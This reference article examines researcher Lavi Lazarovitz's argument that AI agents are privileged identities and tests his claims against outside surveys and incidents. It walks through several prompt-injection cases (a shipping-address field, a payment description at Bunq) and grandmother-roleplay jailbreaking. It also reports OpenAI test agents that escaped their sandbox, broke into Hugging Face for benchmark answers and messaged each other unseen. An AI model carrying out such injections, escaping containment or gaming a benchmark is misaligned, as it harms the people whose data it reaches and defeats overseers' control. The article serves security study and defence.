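# Lavi Lazarovitz on the identity and privilege risks of AI agents

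## Lazarovitz's work and the ideas behind identity security

Lavi Lazarovitz is a security researcher in Israel who led cyber research at CyberArk Labs, the research arm of the identity security company CyberArk. Since early 2025 his talks and writing have turned to AI agents, meaning software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through connected tools. He applies older ideas about accounts, passwords and permissions to these agents. He argues that a company should govern an agent much as it governs an administrator with access to important systems, because the agent's access determines how much harm an attacker can do by taking it over.

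### Identity security in one ordinary case

A company might use a script to back up its customer database every night. At two in the morning, the script logs in to the database unattended, copies every table to a storage server and stops. The database accepts connections only from registered accounts, so an engineer created an account for the script and saved the password in a file stored with it.

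That account is a machine identity, meaning an account or credential that software uses to prove what it is to other systems. The password is a credential, as is an API key (a long string that a program sends with its requests), a token or a certificate. Each grants access to whoever presents it, so a thief who copies the file can log in just as the script does, and the database cannot distinguish between them.

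How much the thief can do depends on the account's entitlements, which are permissions to use a given resource or perform a given action. A backup account has to read every table, so the thief can read every customer's data. If a hurried engineer gave the account full administrator rights to get rid of error messages, the thief can also delete the tables or create new accounts for later use. Security people call both cases privileged access, which covers any access that lets its holder read sensitive data or change important systems.

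Least privilege is the rule of giving an identity only the permissions its task requires. Here, the backup account should only be able to read this one database. The rule doesn't prevent the theft of the password, and a thief could still read everything in the database because the backup job requires that access. But it does prevent the extra damage that the hurried engineer made possible. Identity security extends this work across a whole organisation by finding accounts, protecting their credentials, removing unneeded permissions and monitoring how the accounts behave.

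By CyberArk's count, machine identities far outnumber human ones, and they are hard to protect. In *Building Trust in AI Agents* (2025), an episode of CyberArk's podcast, Lazarovitz gave two reasons why attackers target them. Automation runs day and night, so its tokens must always be available, and they are often stored in poorly secured places. Companies also ask employees for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, but seldom ask it of software, so a stolen token is enough by itself to gain access. His example was an attack on the US Treasury, in which the attacker exploited a flaw in a remote support service from BeyondTrust, found an API key that one of its back-end services used, and used the key to extend the attack.

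### Career, CyberArk Labs and the new owner

Lazarovitz spent 11 years in the Israeli Air Force as a pilot and intelligence officer, then led a team of web security engineers at the company Fireblade, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Lavi Lazarovitz*, a short biography from his time as senior director at the Labs. InfoconDB's *Lavi Lazarovitz*, a conference speaker's page, also lists a master's degree in computer science and cryptography and describes him as running a research team named Group Charlie, which studied emerging technologies. He was head of security research at the Labs when CyberArk (2022) had him on its podcast, and vice president of cyber research a year later.

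The Labs attack systems to learn how to defend them. In CyberArk's *How Generative AI is Reshaping Cyber Threats* (2023), another podcast episode, Lazarovitz said the unit's mission was to represent the attacker inside the company, both to its product teams and in forecasts of future threats. His own job was to guide the research, explain the results to people who would never read the technical version, and make sure the work had some effect. His researchers try to break new technologies when they appear, as they did with Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, which checks an infrared picture of the user. The team showed that an attacker with physical access to a computer could plug in a device that fed the login suitable images. They also tried using AI to turn an ordinary Facebook photograph into an infrared one, but he admitted that the result "wasn't quite right".

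They later took the same approach to agents. Lazarovitz explained in CyberArk's *Why agentic AI is changing the security risk equation* (2025) that the Labs set up agents, manipulated the language models inside them to abuse the agents' privileges, and then worked with the developers of the company's Secure AI Agents product to block the attacks that had worked. He made modest claims for the agents' abilities. In one comparison, his researchers spent about a month and a half testing a product and found four or five serious flaws, while an agent with a human operator found one in a week, a similar pace, though the operator had to do a lot of manual filtering. He expected the technology to improve very soon.

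On 11 February 2026, CyberArk's chief product and technology officer, Regev (2026), announced in *Identity Security Is the Foundation of the AI Era* that the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks had completed its acquisition of CyberArk, and said that customers could still buy CyberArk's products separately. SiliconANGLE (2026) put the price at $25 billion. On 12 May, Palo Alto Networks launched Idira, an identity security platform that incorporates CyberArk's technology. Its launch post, *Idira* (2026), presents the platform as a way to extend controls on privileged access to every human, machine and AI agent identity. Palo Alto Networks also uses the Idira brand for older CyberArk work. Its *Identity's Role in Securing AI*, for instance, gives the name "Idira FuzzyAI" to a Labs tool that generates prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions.

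Lazarovitz's position under the new owner is harder to establish. His last confirmed title, vice president of cyber research at CyberArk Labs, comes from a post of 6 February 2026, five days before Regev's announcement. That post, Lazarovitz and Cherp's *How autonomous AI agents like OpenClaw are reshaping enterprise identity security* (2026), discusses an agent that people had begun installing on their own computers. Palo Alto Networks (2026) published an edited version under the same headline that leaves out the authors' job titles.

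His employer sells products for the problem he describes, and it earns more when companies accept his account of it. His statements also need to be distinguished from the firm's marketing, which is often similar. For example, the phrase "privileged machine identities", used as a label for agents, appears in the title of an October 2025 post that Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic*, a listing of blog posts, credits to his colleague Venu Shastri. The listing credits a November 2025 post on agent security for business leaders to another colleague, Kaitlin Harvey.

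Much of what Lazarovitz has said comes from podcast transcripts, which contain errors. His name appears as "Lavi Litz" in the one from March 2025. The interviewer, David Puner, is a CyberArk editor, so the questions are friendly.

### From attackers' tools to software with keys

In July 2023, Lazarovitz told the CyberArk podcast that he expected generative AI to help attackers most in the early stages of an attack: finding weak spots, writing malware and getting a first foothold, usually by tricking someone. He had just demonstrated such a trick on stage at a company conference, with a faked voice message in which CyberArk's chairman, Udi Mokady, asked him for a research report. He thought the voice was good enough to fool him. In his view, the harder part was the background knowledge that made such a request believable, which attackers could get from stolen personal data and social media.

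He saw the later stages differently. Attackers still relied on credentials and the permissions attached to them to gain higher privileges or move from one server to the next, so he wanted defenders to concentrate on identities. At this point he treated AI as a tool that attackers used, and the access worth stealing as belonging to people and ordinary software. He did not raise the possibility that a model might hold privileges of its own.

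By the autumn of 2024 companies were using chatbots, and the Labs had started attacking those chatbots. In CyberArk's *Jailbreaking AI* (2024), Lazarovitz talked about Operation Grandma, a study in which his colleagues Eran Shimony and Shai Dvash got a chatbot to reveal information by asking it to play their grandmother. This is a form of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore the limits its makers set. In an attack on a labour ministry's chatbot, the method exposed the code that ran the bot, along with internal information that could help an attacker find more flaws.

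This time he did discuss models that hold privileges. He said attackers could use whatever access and permissions a chatbot already had to read data or move on to other systems. They might also gain a foothold on the server where it ran. He acknowledged that the damage so far was modest, and called the exposure of a chatbot's code "pretty limited". He was concerned about the following year or so, when he expected companies to trust these services with wider access and the impact of a compromise to grow as a result. Most AI tools of the time only supported human decisions, and he noted that software vendors were already taking steps to keep chatbots from having highly privileged access. For organisations connecting a model to a database or a cloud account, he recommended least privilege and "assume breach", which means planning as though an attacker has already got in.

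He based the forecast on the history of automation. Software teams had long used servers such as Jenkins to test and install new code automatically. Each server needs credentials for the systems it touches, and attackers went after those credentials. He named the SolarWinds attack as the best-known case. Robotic process automation, which handles routine office work such as copying a submitted form into a database, also had to be trusted with credentials. He said that all of this automation relies on machine identities with a key or some other secret, and that AI would too.

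The comparison with Jenkins explains why an AI service would end up holding valuable credentials and why someone would try to steal them. It is less useful for explaining the grandmother trick, in which the attacker doesn't steal a key but talks to the software that has it, because Jenkins can't be persuaded in conversation. Lazarovitz was aware of both problems in 2024, but the chatbots he was attacking could not yet do much with their access.

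Early in 2025, Lazarovitz and his colleague Maor Franco wrote a post on web-based agents as a new kind of insider threat. In March, he explained on the CyberArk podcast how these agents had developed. The first chatbots answered from their training data. Developers then used retrieval-augmented generation to connect models to outside information, such as a user's email. Later systems could also act, sometimes on behalf of a user and with that user's privileges. Lazarovitz had forecast this wider access the previous October and now took it as given. In February 2026, he and Cherp wrote a post about OpenClaw, which manages email, runs commands on the computer and works through apps such as Slack and GitHub.

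### An agent as three modules

Lazarovitz divides an agent into three modules. The orchestration module holds the agent's task, memory and context. The task is usually written in plain English in a configuration file. The tools module governs how the agent interacts with databases, other services and other agents. The third module is the language model. (The transcript of the November 2025 episode has "model" for "module" in several places.)

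An example from the same CyberArk episode shows how these parts work together. A financial service, which he did not name, ran an agent that let vendors list their recent orders or create invoices. When a vendor asks for the list, the orchestration module supplies the standing instructions and the conversation so far. The language model processes these along with the request and selects the order tool. The tools module then connects to the order database, using a credential that the database accepts, and retrieves the records. Finally, the model processes the records, including the shipping addresses, and writes a list for the vendor.

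Lazarovitz calls the tools module vital because it defines what the agent can and cannot do. Without it, the model could only produce text. A developer can build each connection by hand and put the credentials inside the agent. Alternatively, the developer can keep the connection outside the agent by using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which agents reach external tools and data. Either way, someone decides in advance which tools the agent can reach. The financial service's agent could reach the invoice tool even while it was only listing orders.

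Like an agent, a backup script has a task, a credential and a connection to a database, but an engineer wrote down every step, and the script follows the same steps every night. In March 2025 Lazarovitz named two differences between agents and this older kind of automation, which includes robotic process automation. An agent can handle input that nobody defined beforehand, so an administrator who wants one to check security logs doesn't have to specify each type of log or what to look for in it. An agent can also respond to a new case with a series of actions that nobody scripted.

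Both abilities make least privilege harder to apply. An engineer can read the backup script, see that it only reads tables, and remove every other permission. An agent has no fixed list of steps, so whoever sets it up has to guess which permissions it will need, and granting extra ones keeps it working. Lazarovitz said in November 2025 that many organisations were still trying to get agents to work at all, and that he expected them to tighten permissions afterwards, as they had when they moved to the cloud.

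## Why he treats an AI agent as a privileged identity

Lazarovitz's argument starts with why software needs permissions. "Automation equals trust," he said on CyberArk's podcast in March 2025, using the example of a code pipeline that runs on a Jenkins server. The pipeline runs unattended, so the team has to give it lasting access to the code repository, the test environment and the production systems that customers use. The team trusts the pipeline to do its job and trusts that nobody else will find a way to use it.

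An AI agent that reads security logs needs access to them. If the company later wants it to open support tickets, it also needs a credential for the ticketing system, and the next job brings more permissions. In *AI agents and identity risks*, Lazarovitz (2025) wrote that "every AI agent is an identity" and that agents accumulate entitlements as people give them tasks. He concluded that attackers would come to value agents as they already value other machine identities. In November 2025 he told companies to prepare for a major breach by 2027 in which an agent would be the key factor.

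Automation clearly needs access, because software can't change a system it can't reach. Lazarovitz's claim that agents will accumulate entitlements is a prediction about how companies behave, based on the move to the cloud and on code pipelines, where limits on access came late. A more careful company could build a new agent for each task and give it only the access that task needs.

The word "privileged" fits some agents better than others. In the November episode, the host, David Puner, described agents in general as privileged identities. Lazarovitz said that agents with wider access need more urgent attention, and gave the example of one that can reach a company's entire code repository. An agent that only summarises public news holds no privileged access in the usual sense. Many companies, though, leave machines out of the category altogether. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security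 Landscape* (2026) surveyed 2,930 security decision-makers on how their organisations defined a privileged identity, and only 15% chose the definition that covered machine identities with access to sensitive data.

### Partly machine, partly human

Lazarovitz sees an agent as both a machine identity and a human one. On the machine side, the financial service's agent resembles the backup script because it holds a credential that a thief could copy. The company can make that theft harder by locking the credential in a vault, replacing it often or keeping it outside the agent.

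An agent in a web browser or code editor can work without a key of its own. Suppose a payroll manager signs in to the payroll system and confirms the login with a code on her phone. Her browser holds a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps her signed in. When she later asks the browser's agent to check a payslip, the agent opens the payroll page inside her session, and the payroll system treats the request as hers.

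If the agent then reads a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows them, it uses the manager's access on the attacker's behalf. Keeping API keys in a vault doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to steal them. Lazarovitz made this point on CyberArk's podcast in November 2025 about agents in code editors and in browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas. He called these agents "replicas of us" and compared the danger to a rogue developer or administrator rather than malware that arrives from outside. He therefore wants companies to protect an agent's keys and also to monitor and limit what it does during a session, as they do with human administrators.

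The comparison has limits. Unlike a rogue administrator, who has his own motives, a hijacked agent carries out the instructions of whoever wrote the text it follows. It also has only its user's permissions, so a junior clerk's agent can do roughly what the clerk can. The comparison fits best when the user is a developer or an administrator, as is usually the case for an agent in a code editor. Protecting secrets also helps in the payroll case, because a thief who copies the manager's cookie can take over her session from another computer. Lazarovitz expects more attacks of that kind and describes API keys and access tokens as the machine equivalent of cookies.

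### An equation without numbers

In November 2025 Lazarovitz described the risk from agents as an equation with two factors, "the number of opportunities and the scope of access". Every agent with a credential gives attackers another target, and every permission it holds adds to what they can do after compromising it. He said the Labs had long told customers the same about IT administrators.

He offers no formula, and his wording varies. At one point in the episode he said that more entitlements also create more opportunities for compromise. Later he said that the number of agents determines the opportunities and the entitlements determine the possible impact. The later version is easier to turn into arithmetic. The following example is this reference's own, with invented numbers:

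Expected yearly loss = agents × yearly chance of compromise per agent × loss per compromise

Lazarovitz worries about companies that add agents and widen their access at the same time, because the effects of the two multiply. If a company has 200 agents, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and loses $50,000 per compromise, its expected loss is 200 × 1% × $50,000 = $100,000 a year. If it doubles the number of agents and gives them enough extra access to double the loss per compromise, its expected loss rises to 400 × 1% × $100,000 = $400,000 a year.

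The formula leaves out shared failures. Many agents may depend on the same model, connector or cloud account. If a single flaw had a 1% chance each year of exposing all 200 agents at once, the expected loss would still be $100,000 a year. But if that happened, the company would lose $10 million, when it might have planned for a couple of $50,000 losses.

Averages also don't account for attackers choosing their targets. Suppose ten of the 200 agents could each cost the company $1 million and the others nothing. The average is still $50,000 per agent. But if attackers concentrate on those ten and have a 5% chance of compromising each, the expected loss rises to $500,000. Lazarovitz expects attackers to seek out privileges, so a company that used only averages would probably underestimate its risk.

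The equation also doesn't account for which permissions are combined in one agent. Lazarovitz advises companies to split up large automations, for instance by having one agent analyse logs and another carry out the response. This increases the number of agents, which means more risk under his equation, but it narrows what each can reach. Splitting helps because it keeps certain permissions apart. In the Labs' attack on the financial service, one agent could both read text that a stranger had typed into an order and reach vendors' bank details through its invoice tool.

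### Why attackers want machine credentials

Lazarovitz sees two weaknesses in machine credentials. They are always available, and they lack a second proof of identity (multi-factor authentication). Both weaknesses arise because no person is present. Nobody is there at two in the morning to read a code from a phone, so the script has to log in with only a password.

Evidence from outside his company supports the point about availability. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* covers a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 59% of organisations replaced fewer than half of their machine credentials each quarter. SANS found that teams often feared replacing a credential would break a service and cause downtime. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which draws on data about cloud accounts, reports that the share of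 users in Amazon's cloud with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The share rose similarly in Google's cloud but fell after 2024 to about 13% in Microsoft's.

His example of what a stolen key can do was the attack on the US Treasury in late 2024. According to the department's letter to Congress, quoted in a Reuters report published by KSL, *US Treasury says Chinese hackers stole documents in 'major incident'*, the intruders had obtained a key that BeyondTrust used to secure a cloud service for remote technical support. They used it to override the service's security, reach employees' workstations and open unclassified documents. Fortune (2025) reported that they appear to have taken whatever they found on the hard drives. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security (*Treasury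 Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*, U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2025). China denied responsibility for the attack.

Lazarovitz's March 2025 account is right about the key but differs from BeyondTrust's on how the attack began. He said the attacker exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's own remote support service. BeyondTrust had finished its investigation by then and found, as quoted in The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025), that the attacker used a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to reach a system in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts. The attacker found an infrastructure API key there that worked on a separate account, the one running the remote support service, and used it to reset local passwords and get into the systems of 17 customers. BeyondTrust also found two flaws in its own products during the investigation, which may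 explain the mix-up.

The BeyondTrust case supports his argument about machine credentials. BeyondTrust sells access management, as CyberArk does, yet one of its keys let intruders reach 17 customers. The intruders got what the workstations held, so the scope of their access also limited the theft. But the case involved no AI agent, so it isn't evidence that attackers target agents or that agents make such thefts more common.

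### How many machine identities there are

Lazarovitz relies on his company's ratios of machine to human identities to gauge the number of opportunities. In March 2025 he said there were 45 machine identities for every human one, "before agentic AI", and he expected agents to push the number up. By November he put the ratio at more than 80 to one. The company's figure for 2026 is 109 to one.

All three ratios come from surveys by the research firm Vanson Bourne. The first was almost three years old when Lazarovitz cited it. It appeared in CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022), which drew on 1,750 IT security decision-makers in 12 countries. The exact figure for "more than 80" is 82, from CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), a survey of 2,600 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500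 employees. Vanson Bourne carried out the latest survey in March and April 2026 and this time grouped companies by revenue, starting at about $10 million.

These surveys record what managers report, which may differ from what a scan of their systems would find. According to a footnote in the 2022 release, respondents estimated a related figure, the number of accounts per employee. Vanson Bourne's *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025) describes an effort to keep the scope and sample comparable from year to year. But the firm keeps some questions and adjusts or replaces others each time, and claims comparability only for selected findings.

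The 2026 ratio is especially hard to compare with the earlier ones. It includes 79 AI agents and 30 other machine identities per human, while the total the year before was 82. If the two ratios were comparable, companies would have shed well over half of their other machine identities in a year when the 2025 respondents expected the number to double. More likely, respondents counted differently. Even so, Palo Alto Networks' *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* describes the ratio as "up from 82:1 last year".

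Seventy-nine agents per human would mean 79,000 agents at a company of 1,000 people. In November 2025, Lazarovitz had said that not many generative AI systems were in production. His company also defines machine identity broadly to include service accounts, secrets, certificates and tokens, so a script with one account and one stored password could count twice.

Other companies' estimates vary widely. In a survey of 367 professionals published by AppViewX, which sells certificate management, the analyst firm Enterprise Strategy Group estimated the ratio at 20 to one. The security company Entro reported that the ratio rose from 92 to one to 144 to one within a year, according to SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1*.

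The closest thing to an independent check is data from real cloud accounts collected by Sysdig, a cloud security company with products to sell. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) gives "up to 40,000x" more machine identities than human ones, but that is a maximum. Quinn, in *Machine Identities Now Outnumber Humans 40,000 to 1*, gives averages of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts, or about 45 service accounts per user. According to SC Media's *Sysdig report signals end of human-led cloud defense*, human users made up 2.8% of identities in Sysdig's 2026 data, or about 35 machine identities for each human.

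Counts from real systems are also distorted. Security Boulevard's *Sysdig Report Details Scope of Cybersecurity Challenges* (2025) notes that many of the 2025 identities belonged to machines no longer in use. Microsoft's system also adds a new user each time someone logs in to a new application. Sysdig's figures support the basic claim that machine identities outnumber people many times over in the cloud, but not a climb from 45 to 109.

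Even an exact count of machine identities would not measure risk, because an unused test account would count as much as a key to the production database. The company also asked in its surveys what share of machine identities could reach sensitive data or systems. Multiplying that share by the ratio of machine identities to humans gives a rough number of identities with such access per human.

| Survey | Machine identities per human | Share with sensitive access | Number per human with sensitive access |
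|---|---|---|---|
| CyberArk, 2022 | 45 | 68% | about 31 |
| CyberArk, 2025 | 82 | 42% | about 34 |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | 109 | 40% | about 44 |

The last column is approximate because the wording changed between surveys and the 2026 share covers access to "organizational data" in general. Still, between 2022 and 2025 the headline ratio rose by 82%, while the number of machine identities with sensitive access rose by about 13%. Lazarovitz's equation depends on both the number of agents and what they can access, and the headline ratios measure only the number.

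## How attackers turn an agent's access into harm

The attack that Lazarovitz describes in most detail comes from a CyberArk Labs test of the financial service's agent, which lets vendors list recent orders or create invoices. He explained the steps on CyberArk's podcast in November 2025. The attacker places a small order and types instructions for the language model into the shipping address field. The service saves these instructions in its order database with the rest of the order, and they have no immediate effect.

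Later, a vendor asks the agent to list recent orders and shipping addresses. The agent fetches the records, which contain the attacker's text along with the genuine addresses, and the model follows that text. The agent switches from the order tool to the invoice tool, looks up sensitive details such as the vendor's balance and bank account, puts them in an invoice and sends it to the attacker.

Prompt injection means placing text in an agent's input so that the agent follows an attacker's instructions. Here it led to tool misuse, which means making an agent use a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose. The attacker didn't steal a password or log in to the vendor's account.

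Lazarovitz names two causes. Nobody filtered the address field, so the attacker's instructions reached the model. The agent also had access to the invoice tool, which it didn't need for listing orders. Fixing either would have stopped this attack, but a filter has to recognise the attacker's text, which can be reworded. Without the invoice tool, the agent would have had no way to fetch the bank details, even if the model had tried to obey.

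The agent's access to the invoicing tool may not have been as unnecessary as Lazarovitz suggests. In his December 2025 post, he wrote that the agent's primary function was only to list orders, but he had said on the podcast that vendors could also use it to create invoices. If so, the company couldn't simply remove the tool and would have to withhold it whenever the agent was doing anything other than invoicing.

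Lazarovitz withheld the company's name in November 2025 because CyberArk Labs was still in the disclosure process. CyberArk's *Will AI agents 'get real' in 2026?* describes the attack as an experiment, also without naming the company, and no fuller disclosure seems to have followed. It is therefore unclear which model the agent used, how often the attack worked, or whether the Labs attacked the live service or a copy of it. Another security company has since carried out a very similar attack on a bank, which it named.

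### A two-cent payment at Bunq

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test attack on the AI assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They work for Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 with instructions for the assistant in the payment description. When the victim asks about recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and displays a message that looks like the bank's request to log in again. This message is more convincing than a phishing email because it appears inside the bank's own app and can mention real payments. Bunq then fixed the problem, and Blue41 checked the fix.

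Bunq's assistant already had filters, but according to Blue41, the text got through because it resembled an ordinary payment description and looked harmless on its own. (The current version of Blue41's account does not name the bank.) A filter on the shipping address might also have missed a carefully written instruction.

Fewer permissions would have helped less at Bunq than at the financial service. The assistant did its job by reading the customer's transactions and writing an answer, without misusing a payment tool or sending data to a stranger. An assistant with read-only access could have shown the same message. The bank could apply least privilege to data by withholding payment descriptions from the model when a question doesn't require them, but customers who ask about their transactions often want to know what a payment was for. Blue41 also discussed restricting the links that the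 assistant can show, separating data from instructions and monitoring for unusual answers. These measures control how the assistant handles text and what it displays, without changing its access.

The damage depends mostly on the customer's access. If the message tricks the customer into giving up a password, the attacker may be able to use the account as the customer would. The assistant's access mainly determines how personal, and so how believable, the message is.

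Forcepoint, a security company that found ten prompt injections on live web pages in April 2026, supports Lazarovitz's view. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani said the impact grows with the AI's privileges and rated a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk. That ranking is probably fair, since the ability to make payments makes an agent more dangerous. But the Bunq test shows that an assistant can do harm just by displaying text to someone who trusts it.

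### Agents that work as their user

By February 2025, shortly after OpenAI introduced Operator, Lazarovitz was worried about agents that use a person's access. Operator uses websites by clicking and typing as a person would, so it needed only a web page and a login, whereas older automation usually needed a developer to connect it to each service. In *Web-Based AI Agents*, Lazarovitz and Franco (2025) compared a consumer who has Operator book a weekend away with a company that has it search six months of access logs and check them against staff records, which requires data that few employees can see.

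They called such agents an insider threat, a term that usually means an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. An attacker could steal the token that keeps the agent logged in, trick the agent through prompt injection, or tamper with the underlying AI system so that it leaks data. The post reports no tests of these attacks. Much of it consists of questions, such as who is liable when an agent acts with someone's credentials and whether anyone monitors what it does. Franco worked in product marketing, and the post is better read as an early warning than as evidence.

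A year later, OpenClaw provided actual cases. Lazarovitz and Cherp group its risks into three "pressure points":

- **Device privileges.** An agent on a developer's laptop may be able to read the keys that log in to company servers, or change source code.
- **Exposed secrets.** Agents often keep API keys in ordinary files. OpenClaw also stores its memory as unencrypted text, so a thief can learn about the user as well as take the keys.
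- **Behaviour in session.** The agent has its user's permissions but may do things the user never intended.

They also borrow the "lethal trifecta" from the security researcher Simon Willison. In their version, it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and authority to act for a user. The financial service's agent had all three, but the attack on Bunq's assistant needed only the first two.

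The findings they cite came from four outside teams, and most involve familiar kinds of security failure. Mav Levin of DepthFirst discovered a conventional software flaw that could leak a user's tokens and let an attacker run commands if the user clicked a malicious link. A team at Wiz led by Gal Nagli examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces the exposure of 1.5 million API tokens and 35,000 email addresses to a misconfigured database, a mistake that could happen on any website. About 17,000 people were behind the agents, roughly 88 agents each.

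Koi Security checked 2,857 "skills" on ClawHub, a marketplace for these OpenClaw add-ons, and found that 341 were malicious. Of these, 335 came from a single campaign that spread software for stealing passwords and other data. By 16 February 2026, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Only the fourth team, at Permiso, reported attacks that clearly depended on manipulating the model. Malicious posts and skills had led agents to corrupt their own memory files and attempt unauthorised cryptocurrency transactions.

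Access still matters in these cases because it determines what an attacker gains from an ordinary flaw. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, says that OpenClaw doesn't isolate a skill from the agent's authority. Whoever writes a malicious skill can therefore act through every account the agent is logged in to. In a separate study of agents built with two popular frameworks, Unit 42 blamed successful attacks on models that can't reliably resist prompt injection and on badly configured or flawed tools. Managing permissions would reduce the damage from such failures, but most of the problems found in OpenClaw first needed better software and a better-policed marketplace.

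### Does access limit the damage every time?

OWASP, a community project that publishes security guidance, has a top ten list of risks to agents. Lazarovitz said on the podcast that the Labs had analysed each attack on the list, and that in each one the scope of the agent's access determines how much harm the attack could do. He discussed four: hijacking an agent's behaviour, poisoning its memory, tampering with its supply chain and misusing its tools.

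He must have been using a draft, because OWASP released the final list about two weeks later. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes all ten entries and links six to named incidents. The last column below was added to test his claim and is not part of OWASP's list.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Whose access limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
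| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text redirects the agent | The agent's |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | The agent's |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials take the agent beyond its intended scope | The agent's, plus that of the leaked credentials |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component the agent relies on | The agent's |
| Unexpected code execution | Crafted input leads the agent to run harmful code | That of the account running the code |
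| Memory and context poisoning | False memories change later behaviour | The agent's, including any it receives later |
| Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents | That of every agent misdirected |
| Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through linked systems | That of every system in the chain |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation wins a person's approval for something harmful | The person's |
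| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended goals | The agent's, plus whatever it can obtain |

The claim holds for the whole list only if "access" includes the access of every person and system the attack reaches. That makes it close to a truism, since nobody can damage a system they have no way to affect. A more useful version is that a company can limit the damage by cutting the agent's own permissions. This fits goal hijacking and tool misuse well, but it fits human-agent trust exploitation poorly. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes emotional manipulation and fake explanations in that category, and an agent that can't make payments might still persuade a finance manager to make one.

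Rogue agents pose a different difficulty, because cutting permissions works only if the agent can't acquire new ones.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents acquired new access on a large scale. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder took credentials and reached a limited set of internal datasets, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the system used.

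Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. The agents ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server. They got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to look for them, using exposed user credentials and more unknown flaws. Once inside, they collected further credentials and moved on to other systems.

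OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller role. The agents used the package server to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in the messages. Some agents continued the attack for days after finding the string they had to submit, because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it.

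In its first statement, OpenAI emphasised how narrowly the models had focused on the test. In August, it added that training had reinforced attempts to probe the environment, which may have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had noticed messages and unapproved internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a package server outage in July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

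This is a problem for Lazarovitz's risk equation, in which the company decides the scope of access. OpenAI had given the agents little access to outside systems, but they obtained much more. An inventory of their permissions on the first day would have badly underestimated what they could reach.

His advice about credentials is better supported. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. Like him, it recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. Those measures would have protected the systems under attack regardless of the agents' initial permissions.

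### How quickly bug-finding agents improved

Eight months before the intrusion, Lazarovitz was fairly unimpressed by agents that look for security flaws, and said no agent's abilities had surprised him yet. In the Labs' trial, the agent and its operator roughly kept pace with his researchers. But they found only one serious flaw, which is too few to establish a rate, and he didn't say how many people were on the team.

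The Labs themselves soon had better results. In January, Thompson (2026) reported in *Inside CyberArk Labs* that a tool named Vulnhalla had found flaws in several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, in two days and for less than $80. Vulnhalla runs an established code scanner and uses a language model to discard false alarms, which automates some of the filtering the operator had done by hand. It is narrower than the agent in the trial, and it works on published code.

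By July, OpenAI's agents were finding unknown flaws in live systems without seeing the source code, and combining them into an intrusion that no person directed. They used an enormous amount of computation, so comparing them with one agent and one operator isn't fair. Still, Lazarovitz had expected the technology to improve very soon, and it did. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

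Models have left test environments in other cases besides Hugging Face. OpenAI has disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models reached the public internet during security evaluations. Agents this capable can also gain access by breaking security controls, so a list of their permissions doesn't cover everything they can do.

### The forecast of a major breach

Lazarovitz forecast a major breach by 2027 with an agent as the key factor. Taken literally, the forecast came true within eight months, when agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion from beginning to end. OpenAI called the intrusion unprecedented. Whether it was "major" is open to dispute, since the agents gained administrator-level control of several server clusters but obtained only limited private data. Lazarovitz never defined "major" or gave a probability, which makes the forecast easy to satisfy.

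The reasons Lazarovitz gave for his forecast pointed to another kind of breach, in which attackers take over a company's own agent and use the permissions it has accumulated. At Hugging Face, no outsider had hijacked the agents, which belonged to a developer that was trying to contain them. The tests at Bunq and the financial service show that such a takeover is possible, and the malicious OpenClaw skills show that criminals are interested in agents. But none of these was a major breach through a company's own overprivileged agent. If "by 2027" meant before the year begins, less than a month remains for one to happen within his forecast.

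## The controls he recommends and what each can stop

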